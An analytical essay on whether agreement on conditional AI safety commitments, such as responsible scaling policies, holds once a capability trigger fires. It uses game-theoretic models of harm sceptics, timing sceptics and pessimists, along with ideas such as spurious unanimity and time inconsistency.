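# Whether agreement on conditional AI commitments survives once the trigger fires

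## Conditional AI commitments and the compromise they offered

A conditional AI commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. If an AI model reaches a certain dangerous capability, called the trigger or threshold, its developer must delay releasing the model or developing it further until certain safeguards are in place. Companies adopted the first of these commitments in 2023. Advocates hoped that people who disagreed sharply about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on them.

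Two people can sign the same conditional promise for different reasons. The pessimist, who expects models to reach the triggering capability within a couple of years, signs because she wants the safeguards and thinks she will soon get them. The optimist, who expects the capability decades from now or not at all, signs because he thinks the promise will require only a few tests. These labels refer only to when each expects the trigger to fire. The two agree in the sense that both have endorsed the same sentence, but at least one of their forecasts is wrong. If it is the optimist's, he will have to adopt safeguards he never expected to need, and the agreement may not survive.

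### The parts of the promise

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and then urged companies to adopt it. His fullest account of how it works is Karnofsky (2024), *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In it, he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the AI company that published the first policy of this kind, and that the marriage gives him financial exposure to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

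His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The promise specifies a capability, a test for it, safeguards, and a delay if the safeguards are late.

The capability has to be specific enough for someone to check. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and sets it at the point where the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe this person as having a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

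Testing is harder because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting volunteers make and release the weapon. Researchers can approximate it by giving people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without, but these trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service, see where the advice makes a difference, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. When Karnofsky wrote, most testers simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

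These question-and-answer tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a low score is much stronger evidence than a high one. A model that answers badly would make a poor adviser, and its developer can argue that the tripwire is still far off. But even with a high score, the model might still fail to get a novice through months of practical work.

Developers also want some warning, because a model can gain a lot of ability between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would set off the test somewhat before it reached the capability that worried people.

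The example then requires two safeguards. First, determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, so there can be no easy "jailbreaks", which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Second, terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse.

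If a developer cannot manage both, Karnofsky's commitment forbids it to deploy or even store the model. He notes that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. The pause makes the commitment expensive. A company that promised only to work on safeguards could keep its word and still release the model on schedule.

A year earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had also asked for accountability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists accountability alongside limits, protections, evaluation and response. It says outsiders should be able to verify that a company is keeping its promises, and the company should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. The people who designed these commitments evidently saw early on that a company might be tempted to change them.

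### What each side expected to get

Karnofsky argued that a conditional commitment could be "an appealing compromise" between people who think the capability in question could emerge imminently and people who think it is very far off, if it comes at all. The first group might expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while the second might expect it to require little beyond running tests.

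Both sides' expectations are reasonable, but they cannot both come true. Each side accepts the deal because it expects an outcome the other thinks unlikely. That is a good reason to sign, but it makes the signatures weak evidence that anyone has agreed to the burden of carrying out the commitment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also makes the optimist's case that, apart from the expense of designing and running the tests, conditional commitments need not slow AI development while the conditions remain unmet. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked in 2023, wrote in early 2025 that the approach is "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress". It was asking for research proposals at the time because it worried that the tests were not mature enough for this use.

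Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make a more guarded claim in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that if-then commitments "partially escape" the need for prediction because the signers agree in advance who must act and how, without having to predict when. The escape is only partial because people can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that can block action just as a disagreement about forecasts would.

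At the outset, METR meant these policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if the fears proved overblown. METR added in parentheses that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

Karnofsky's own argument from 2023 is more revealing than the later paper, because he also set out what he would have preferred. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause at once, everywhere, with regulation behind it. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and did not think adequate protection could be ready in that time. He also thought it would be hard to build a big coalition for such a pause, and he described three kinds of doubter:

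- people who found the risks far off, far-fetched or ridiculous;
- people who thought the risks might be real and close but expected security and safety research to keep up, partly because researchers learn more from more advanced models;
- people who thought the risks real and close but perhaps fairly small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

He hoped all of them could support a pause that would begin only under stated conditions, and he thought a broad consensus would make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get. He did not think the first list of conditions had to be right. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to accept that a pause might ever be necessary, and they could then revise the conditions.

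These doubters do not all disagree about dates, though the 2024 paper divides people into just two camps by when they expect the capability. A *timing sceptic* doubts only the date and will accept the safeguards once the capability arrives. A *harm sceptic* expects the trigger late or never and also doubts that the danger would justify the safeguards, so will object to them if the trigger fires. So will someone who expected the capability all along but puts American leadership ahead of a small risk. Any of them might sign while the trigger looks distant or the terms look vague, but only the timing sceptic accepts the burden of the safeguards by signing.

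The pessimist may also have been offered less than it seemed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written while he was an Anthropic employee, Karnofsky recalls that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to hurry with their safeguards, test practices that regulators might later require, and build common knowledge of the risks, and he thought none of this depended on ironclad promises. A pessimist who had read Anthropic's pledge to pause could reasonably have expected more. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

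### From one company to an industry practice

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general case for such policies. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and warned that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly follow. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, Anthropic described its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind its models as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework by the time Karnofsky's paper appeared. These published company policies, which link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs, are now usually called *frontier safety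 frameworks*.

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025. The signers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

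That is a strong promise for so many competitors to make together. But according to the copy of the text kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the signers also stated that their approaches "may evolve", in which case they would publish their reasons. Any signer could therefore revise its framework later and still comply with the Seoul terms, provided it explained the change.

The frameworks that followed differ most in what companies commit to do once the trigger fires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, lists the frameworks of twelve companies. For their highest risk levels, OpenAI committed to halt further development until its safeguards met a stated standard, and Meta committed to stop development. NVIDIA's highest level calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its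 own AI ethics committee. Optimists at NVIDIA and Meta have therefore accepted quite different commitments, although both companies have a framework and count as having joined the consensus.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to these documents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks than before, but that these had "weak teeth": some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

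### Five outcomes when a trigger nears

A developer whose model is approaching a threshold has at least five options and can pursue more than one at a time, so observers are being too coarse when they ask, as they tend to, only whether the company kept or broke its promise.

The developer can comply in full by accepting that the model has the capability, putting the promised safeguards in place at the promised strength, and waiting if they are not ready. The pessimist then gets what she signed for, and the optimist bears the burden. How much we learn about the agreement from this depends on how heavy the burden is. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and model theft, in May 2025 at reasonable cost to the company. A signer who would resist a long pause might accept a cost of that size without much argument.

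A developer can comply with a lowered standard by settling on an easier reading of the required safeguards and then announcing that they are in place. There can be a lot of room for this even when nobody intends to cheat. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people at Anthropic thought the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower. He considers the stricter aim unrealistic for the time available. Compliance under either reading would look much the same from outside.

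The signers can also dispute whether the trigger has fired. In practice, a trigger fires when the body responsible for the decision accepts that the model has reached the threshold, and the evidence may be inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. The response then depends on where the burden of proof lies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold, so they applied the safeguards as a precaution. A developer that required proof of danger could have done nothing in response to similar results.

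A fourth course is to use an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards, usually because a competitor has not adopted comparable ones. The developer then concedes that the capability exists without the protection, and goes ahead anyway. Unlike a dispute over the evidence, this leaves a record of the failure, at least if the clause requires the developer to admit relying on it.

Finally, the developer can rewrite the promise, even before the trigger fires. A company that expects to reach a threshold with burdensome requirements can change the terms first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it restructured its policy before its models had reached the higher capability levels. Counting only commitments broken after a trigger fired misses such cases, because the optimistic party leaves the agreement before its obligations take effect.

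## Why people with opposed forecasts can sign the same commitment

Signing a conditional commitment has some effects at once and others only if the trigger fires. A company that signs gets some goodwill from customers, staff and regulators straight away, and it has to start paying for tests. If the trigger fires, it also has to pay for the safeguards, and it gets whatever protection they provide. A party should sign when

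S + p(B − C) > 0

Here S is the gain or loss from signing, whatever happens later, and p is the signer's own probability that the trigger will fire during the years it is planning for. B is the harm that the signer thinks compliance would avert, and C is the cost of complying, including any delay to a product. The rule assumes that the signer expects to comply, but whether it will still want to when the time comes is a separate decision.

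Signing can bring immediate benefits even to someone who thinks the trigger will never fire. Karnofsky argued that a commitment gives test designers a clear target and helps a developer plan which safeguards it will need by when. But signing can also bring an immediate loss, because someone who would otherwise campaign for rules now may have to drop that campaign to join a broad coalition.

### Three signers and one cost

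Suppose that complying would cost each signer 100, in arbitrary units.

The harm sceptic gains 5 units from signing and thinks the trigger has a 5 percent chance of firing. If it fires, he will give up 100 units for safeguards that he thinks would avert only 40 units of harm, a net loss of 60. At a 5 percent chance, his expected loss is 3, so he expects to gain 2 overall and signs.

The timing sceptic has the same forecast and also gains 5 from signing, but he thinks the safeguards would avert 150. Compliance would therefore be worth a net 50 to him. At his odds, that adds 2.5, for a total expected gain of 7.5.

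The pessimist loses 30 by giving up her campaign. She puts the chance of the trigger firing at 60 percent and thinks the safeguards would avert 400, so she expects a net gain of 0.6 × 300 − 30, or 150.

| Signer | S | p | B | Result if the trigger never fires | Result if it fires and the signer complies | Expected gain | Wants the deal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm sceptic | 5 | 0.05 | 40 | +5 | −55 | 2 | p is below about 0.083 |
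| Timing sceptic | 5 | 0.05 | 150 | +5 | +55 | 7.5 | p has any value |
| Pessimist | −30 | 0.6 | 400 | −30 | +270 | 150 | p is above 0.1 |

These numbers are only an illustration. In the two "result" columns, the harm sceptic comes out ahead only if the trigger never fires, the pessimist only if it does, and the timing sceptic either way.

Suppose the harm sceptic and the pessimist discuss the evidence and settle on one forecast, p. He wants the deal only if 5 − 60p is positive, so p must be below about 0.083, while she wants it only if 300p − 30 is positive, so p must be above 0.1. No value of p satisfies both, and at 0.09 neither would sign. Better evidence would therefore end their agreement if it led them to the same forecast.

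The timing sceptic and the pessimist don't have this problem. Any shared forecast above 0.1 is enough. At 0.2, for example, he expects to gain 15 and she expects to gain 30.

The two sceptics have the same forecast and the same immediate reward, and both have signed. To tell them apart, one would have to ask what they would think of the safeguards if dangerous AI came, rather than when they expect it to come.

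### How far apart the forecasts were in 2026

A gap between 5 percent and 60 percent is realistic, because informed people disagreed this much in 2026, at least about AI in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' median figures of 80 percent and 25 percent gives, very roughly, a 20 percent chance by 2039.

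Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That is about two decades earlier than the panel's median forecast.

Some of this gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The institute defines it as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system could meet his definition but not the institute's if it was too expensive or was poor at one occupation.

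The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The groups were still up to nine years apart, even though this question was narrower and everyone was given the same definition.

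None of these milestones is the kind of trigger that matters for a commitment. A model might help a novice make a weapon long before it could do every office job. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore reasonably assign a high probability to a particular company's biological threshold being crossed, and would be wrong to sign assuming that the trigger must be as far off as AGI.

There is also some reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. This is a point in favour of the pessimist, though 18 months of results can't settle whether a forecast for 2047 is right.

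Individual forecasts also change a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a set of published forecasts, and only one of its forecasters moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. A shift like that could change the harm sceptic's decision, since he would no longer sign if his estimate rose from 5 percent to a little over 8. The same change could make the timing sceptic like the deal slightly better.

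### Agreement for opposite reasons

Philippe Mongin called agreements like the one between the harm sceptic and the pessimist "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) criticises a basic rule of welfare economics. The Pareto principle holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, an observer judging on society's behalf should prefer it too. Mongin thought this was right only if people also shared their reasons. If they have the same preference for conflicting reasons, their unanimity gives the observer no reason to go along with them.

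Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that their backward way of life will disappear, and they are glad. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone wants it, and everyone does. Mongin claims that the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

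The mathematics is short. Suppose option *a* gives outcome *c* if event *E* happens and outcome *d* if it doesn't, while option *b* gives them the other way round. A person's expected gain from choosing *a* over *b* is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)]

where P is the person's probability and U is how much the person values an outcome. One person thinks *E* is likely and prefers *c*, so both brackets are positive. Another thinks *E* is unlikely and prefers *d*, so both are negative. The product is positive for both of them, and they both choose *a*. They disagree about the facts and about what they want, and the two disagreements cancel out.

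The harm sceptic and the pessimist fit this pattern. The sceptic thinks the trigger is unlikely to fire and would regret it if it fired under the deal, while the pessimist thinks it is likely to fire and would be glad of the safeguards. Such pairs are easy to find. Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of rational choice, two people will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

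He argues that an observer needs reasons to make a judgement, and that a bare preference isn't a reason, because people may prefer things out of taste or without having considered the consequences. So the observer has to rely on people's own reasons for their preferences. If those reasons contradict each other, the observer has no way to choose between them. The vote for the bridge is then no evidence that it is a good idea, though this doesn't show that it is a bad one.

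For AI commitments, the observer might be a government deciding whether to turn company promises into law. A legislator who treats the sixteen Seoul signatures as sixteen endorsements of the safeguards is in the same position as Mongin's international organisation.

Mongin considered a stricter principle, under which unanimity counts only when people rank both the probabilities and the outcomes the same way. Every pair in the table fails it. The timing sceptic thinks the trigger probably won't fire and the pessimist thinks it probably will, so their agreement is spurious by this standard, even though the sceptic would also sign if he shared the pessimist's forecast.

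Mongin himself was dissatisfied with the stricter principle, for a different reason. Two people can agree completely and both be wrong if each has only half the evidence. Suppose they each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks both whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, and both answer odd. Each would say that only after drawing a white ball, since the other has probably drawn a black one. The observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. AI developers could similarly agree and be wrong if each knows only the test results of its own unreleased models.

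### A test for whether a deal is a bet

Economists later proposed a more forgiving standard. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) starts with two people, Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill will get them if it isn't. Each expects to end up with about $1.33. But there are only two dollars, so they couldn't both expect to gain if they agreed on the probability.

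They contrast this with a start-up. Agnes has an idea that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30 percent but will put up the $1 million for half the profit. At those odds, he expects to gain $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree about the odds more than Ann and Bill do, but their deal doesn't depend on that disagreement. If Barry came to share Agnes's estimate, both would still want to go ahead.

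Gilboa and colleagues draw a two-part test from this. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their actual beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would still lead all of them to prefer it if they all held it. Nobody needs to hold that belief, and it doesn't have to lie between the beliefs they do hold, because if each of them could be wrong, they could all be wrong at once.

The timing sceptic and the pessimist pass this test with any shared forecast above 0.1. The harm sceptic and the pessimist narrowly fail it, at least with the numbers in the table. If the pessimist lost only 20 by signing, she would want the deal at any p above about 0.067, and a shared forecast of 0.075 would suit them both. If she lost nothing, any shared forecast above zero and below 0.083 would suit them both. Whether these two are betting against each other therefore depends a good deal on how much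 she loses by signing.

Whether the deal passes also depends on why the harm sceptic's B is so low. The calculation changed only p, which is right if the two signers differ in their values, for instance because he would accept some risk of catastrophe to keep his country ahead in AI. But if he doubts a fact, such as whether a model's advice would get a novice through the laboratory work, then B is partly a belief and can change under the test too. If he adopted the pessimist's whole outlook, with p at 0.6 and B at 400, he would expect to gain 185, and the deal would pass.

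To pass the test, a deal needs only some shared belief that would support it, however far that belief is from what the signers think now. The two sceptics' deal passes easily because they already share a forecast of 5 percent, yet they will want opposite things if the trigger fires. A deal that passes doesn't need a disagreement about the odds, but it may still not last.

The test is easier to apply in finance, where a regulator who knows how a pension fund values gains and losses can check a trade without asking for the fund's forecasts. With AI, people publish their forecasts all the time, but a company's private estimate of what the safeguards would cost, or how much good they would do, is much harder to find out.

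The test may also be too demanding for people who have no definite forecast. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition might be too narrow for them. Many people have no definite forecast about AI. A harm sceptic who could say only that p was between 2 and 30 percent would expect a gain of 3.8 at the bottom of his range and a loss of 13 at the top. If he were cautious, he would refuse to sign. A timing sceptic with the same range could sign without narrowing it down.

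### The case for signing anyway

Negotiation researchers are much more optimistic about deals of this kind. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* recommends them when two parties can't agree on a forecast. For example, if a builder promises to finish a room in two months and the homeowner doesn't believe it, they can agree on a 5 percent bonus if the work is on time and a 5 percent penalty if it is late.

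Suppose the builder puts the chance of finishing on time at 90 percent and the homeowner puts it at 30. The builder expects to gain 4 percent of the fee from the clause, and the homeowner expects to save 2 percent. On its own, the clause is as much a bet as Ann and Bill's. But it lets the building work go ahead, which both of them want. It also gives the builder a reason to hurry, and a builder who was lying about the schedule would be reluctant to accept it. *It's a Bet!*, a paper on the psychology of negotiation, likewise treats differing expectations as a basis for agreement, and argues that negotiators who explore their options thoroughly are the most likely to find such agreements.

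A conditional AI commitment can have side benefits whichever forecast is right, such as getting a developer to build better tests and plan its security earlier. Dismissing the whole agreement as a bet would overlook these benefits.

Another defence comes from law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. On this view, it would be a mistake to require the signers of an AI commitment to settle their dispute about the future before signing.

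Sunstein's account fits the timing sceptic and the pessimist well. They agree that a model with this capability would need these safeguards, and they don't have to agree on when it will arrive. The harm sceptic and the pessimist don't share even that narrow reason. The account fits best when the text is specific, because Sunstein describes people who agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the abstractions behind it. Signers who promise "adequate" safeguards have done the opposite, agreeing on an abstraction and leaving the particulars for later.

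Mongin leaves room for agreements with mixed motives. He notes that voters can elect a president unanimously for strategic reasons, and some may even like the winner least of all the candidates. The election is still legitimate because the voters made a decision and democracy gives decisions authority. Similarly, a company that signs a commitment for a reason nobody else shares has still made a promise, and others can hold it to the text. Mongin objects to treating the signatures as evidence that the text is wise.

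### What a bet has and a commitment lacks

Ann and Bill's bet only moves two dollars between them, but the deal between the harm sceptic and the pessimist can produce an overall gain, because safeguards can prevent harm that would otherwise happen. If the units in the table were comparable between people, the pessimist's gain of 270 would far exceed the harm sceptic's loss of 55. At a shared forecast of 0.2, the pessimist would expect to gain 30 and the harm sceptic would expect to lose 7, so she could pay him 10 and leave both of them better off. No payment could leave both Ann and Bill better off at a shared forecast, because whatever one expected to gain, the other would expect to lose.

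It is harder to tell whether a conditional AI commitment has been triggered than to settle a bet on oil or enforce a builder's deadline. The market publishes the oil price, and neither party can dispute it. The builder's deadline is nearly as clear if someone independent inspects the work. One reader who commented on the Harvard page had agreed on exact plans, an independent inspection and a penalty of $250 for each day's delay. A capability threshold has no equivalent of the market price, and under a voluntary policy, the company that would have to pay for the safeguards usually decides whether its own model has reached the threshold.

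That company may also know more than anyone else about how close the model is. The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns of this problem in ordinary contracts, where a homeowner who bets against the builder's schedule may end up paying the bonus because the builder had better information.

The homeowner can collect the penalty by paying the builder less, and Ann and Bill could give their two dollars to a friend to hold. The Harvard page calls contingent contracts self-enforcing because the terms already cover the surprise and nobody has to renegotiate. But a developer that loses its bet has to change its own conduct, for example by improving security or delaying a release, and nobody is holding that stake for the other signers. The pessimist gave up her 30 when she dropped her campaign, but the harm sceptic doesn't owe his 100 until after the trigger fires, and he has to hand it over himself.

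## What changes for each signer when the condition comes true

When the trigger fires, the harm sceptic has little reason to hand over the 100 he promised. He already has the goodwill he earned by signing, and the event he gave a 5 percent chance has happened. He still thinks the safeguards will avert only 40 units of harm, so he expects a net loss of 60 from keeping the promise. He could have worked this out when he signed, and may have done so.

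Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce in advance may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even when everyone has the same goal and policymakers know exactly what effect their actions will have.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could try to discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the better policy, and the builders know this. Unless a law forbids it, people build the houses and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once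 an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

The mathematics needs only two periods. Let W stand for how well things turn out for society, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each period, and π₂ for the government's policy in the second period. A government that waits until then to choose π₂ will look for the point where

∂W/∂π₂ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

This counts the policy's direct effect and its effect on what people do next. A government choosing in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

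(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂W/∂x₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much people's early decisions depend on the policy they expect later. On the flood plain, it reflects the houses people build because they expect dams. By the second period, those houses are standing whatever the government does, so the government ignores the extra term and builds the dams. The two choices are the same only if the extra term is zero.

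Kydland and Prescott argue that even when a policymaker weighs the whole future correctly, nothing makes her consider how people's expectations of her policy affected their earlier decisions.

People act on an AI commitment before its trigger fires because they believe the promise. The pessimist drops her campaign, and a regulator may hold off on new rules. Once the trigger fires, the company has already benefited from those decisions and can't lose that benefit retroactively.

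In the flood plain case, everyone wants the dams by the time the government builds them. But when the harm sceptic leaves the agreement, he creates a conflict with the pessimist, who loses safeguards that she thinks would avert 400, after giving up her campaign to get them. If she foresees this, she should discount his signature from the start, just as the builders discounted the government's threat.

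Much like an insurer, he accepts a 5 percent chance of losing 60 in return for a premium of 5, which is sound business. An insurer might also prefer not to pay after the fire, but a court can force it to.

### The price of leaving

Once p is 1, a signer has two losses to compare. Complying costs C − B. Leaving costs E, the exit cost, which is whatever the signer would lose in reputation, law or money by abandoning or weakening the commitment. A signer who cares only about these amounts will comply if

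C − B ≤ E

For the harm sceptic, C − B is 60. If his exit cost is 50, he leaves because doing so saves him 10. An exit cost of 60 or more would keep him in the agreement. The timing sceptic would stay even without an exit cost, because he thinks the safeguards will avert 150 at a cost of 100. The pessimist also wants the safeguards.

The goodwill from signing gives the harm sceptic no separate reason to stay. If he would lose that goodwill by leaving, the 50 already includes it.

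A low exit cost also makes people more willing to sign. With an exit cost of 50, a signer who would otherwise lose 60 when the trigger fires can lose at most 50. That raises his expected gain at signing from 2 to 2.5, and he would sign if p, the probability that the trigger fires, were below 0.1. With an exit cost of 10, he would sign at any p below 0.5. Organisers can therefore get more signatures by lowering the exit cost, but the people they add will leave when the trigger fires.

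### Amending the promise early

The harm sceptic may be able to rewrite the commitment before the trigger fires and lose little by doing so. No model has crossed the threshold at that point, so critics can't point to a danger he is ignoring, and he can present the change as routine maintenance. Suppose he loses 10 by quietly amending the commitment this way.

If he leaves the text alone, he faces a probability p of having to pay 50 to get out later. He should therefore amend it if 50p is greater than 10, or if his p is above 0.2.

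He would have refused to sign at any p above 0.1, so between 0.1 and 0.2 he regrets signing but stays. An observer would see nothing unusual during this time, because the company would still publish its policy, run its tests and appear on the list. If a run of strong test results then pushed his forecast past 0.2, he would amend.

This assumes he has only one chance to decide on the amendment before the trigger might fire. If he can revisit the question every few months, he may prefer to wait for better evidence, though he risks waiting too long.

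Harsher penalties for leaving after the trigger fires can make early amendment more likely. Suppose the loss from leaving rises from 50 to 80. The other signer would then comply if the trigger fired, at a net loss of 60, so he should amend early once 60p is greater than 10, where p is the probability that the trigger fires. This lowers the threshold for p from 0.2 to about 0.17. To keep him in, the pessimist would have to penalize early amendment too.

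The model therefore predicts that signers will weaken their promises before the trigger fires, as they come to expect it sooner. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite tests this prediction.

Timing alone would be weak evidence that a company was escaping its obligations, because a signer might change the policy early after discovering that a safeguard works badly. The choice of which terms to change is more useful evidence. A harm sceptic has a reason to keep the terms that are easy to meet and drop the ones he thinks are more burdensome than they are worth. Someone correcting a mistake might replace an easy safeguard that doesn't work with a more demanding one.

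### Compliance costs more when AI is more valuable

So far, the cost of compliance, C, has stayed at 100. But much of it may come from delaying a product, and the cost of that delay depends on what the product is worth when the trigger fires.

Suppose 20 of the original 100 pays for filters and security, and the other 80 is income lost during a delay. If the model earns three and a half times as much per month by the time the trigger fires, the same delay costs 280, and the total rises to 300.

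| Signer | B | Exit cost needed if C = 100 | Exit cost needed if C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm sceptic | 40 | 60 | 260 |
| Timing sceptic | 150 | none | 150 |
| Pessimist | 400 | none | none |

The timing sceptic now wants to leave as well, because the safeguards cost 300 and avert only 150 in harm. His view of the danger has not changed. If he had foreseen this cost, he would have expected to lose 2.5 by signing at his original 5 percent forecast. The pessimist still wants the safeguards, although her gain when the trigger fires has fallen from 300 to 100.

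A trigger fires because a model has become very capable, and a model that could guide a novice through difficult laboratory work could also be useful to a legitimate biologist. The relevant value of C is the cost in the futures where the trigger fires, so someone who estimates it from today's products, or from an average of all possible futures, will tend to get it too low.

In those futures, outsiders may also object more strongly to a delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a panel expects a world of rapid progress to have over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate and a ten-year jump in life expectancy. A harm sceptic in that world could argue that a pause would lead to more deaths, an argument that would have been much weaker when he signed.

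But the danger may grow too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. If the timing sceptic's B and C both tripled, he would think the safeguards averted 450 in harm at a cost of 300, and would be happier with the deal than before.

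Much then depends on whose losses and benefits the signer counts. A company itself loses income from a delay, while everyone shares the benefit of averting a catastrophe, so its C will probably rise faster than its B unless it gives a lot of weight to harm to strangers. A government also counts the harm to its citizens, so it might want the safeguards more as AI becomes more powerful, even while the companies it regulates want them less.

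The delay is also the part of the promise under the most pressure. If the harm sceptic could drop it but keep the filters and security, he would pay 20 instead of 300. He might pay that willingly if he thought these measures alone averted more than 20 of his 40. A company in his position could remove only the pause and keep most of the text of its policy.

### From "when" to "how bad"

The optimist learns from the trigger that his forecast was wrong, but he learns much less about how harmful the capability will be. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about the AI risk debate, divides the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A fired trigger settles the factual premise that a model has a certain capability. The harm sceptic can accept this and still reject the causal claim that the capability will lead to catastrophe, or the moral claim that preventing a catastrophe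 would justify the sacrifices required.

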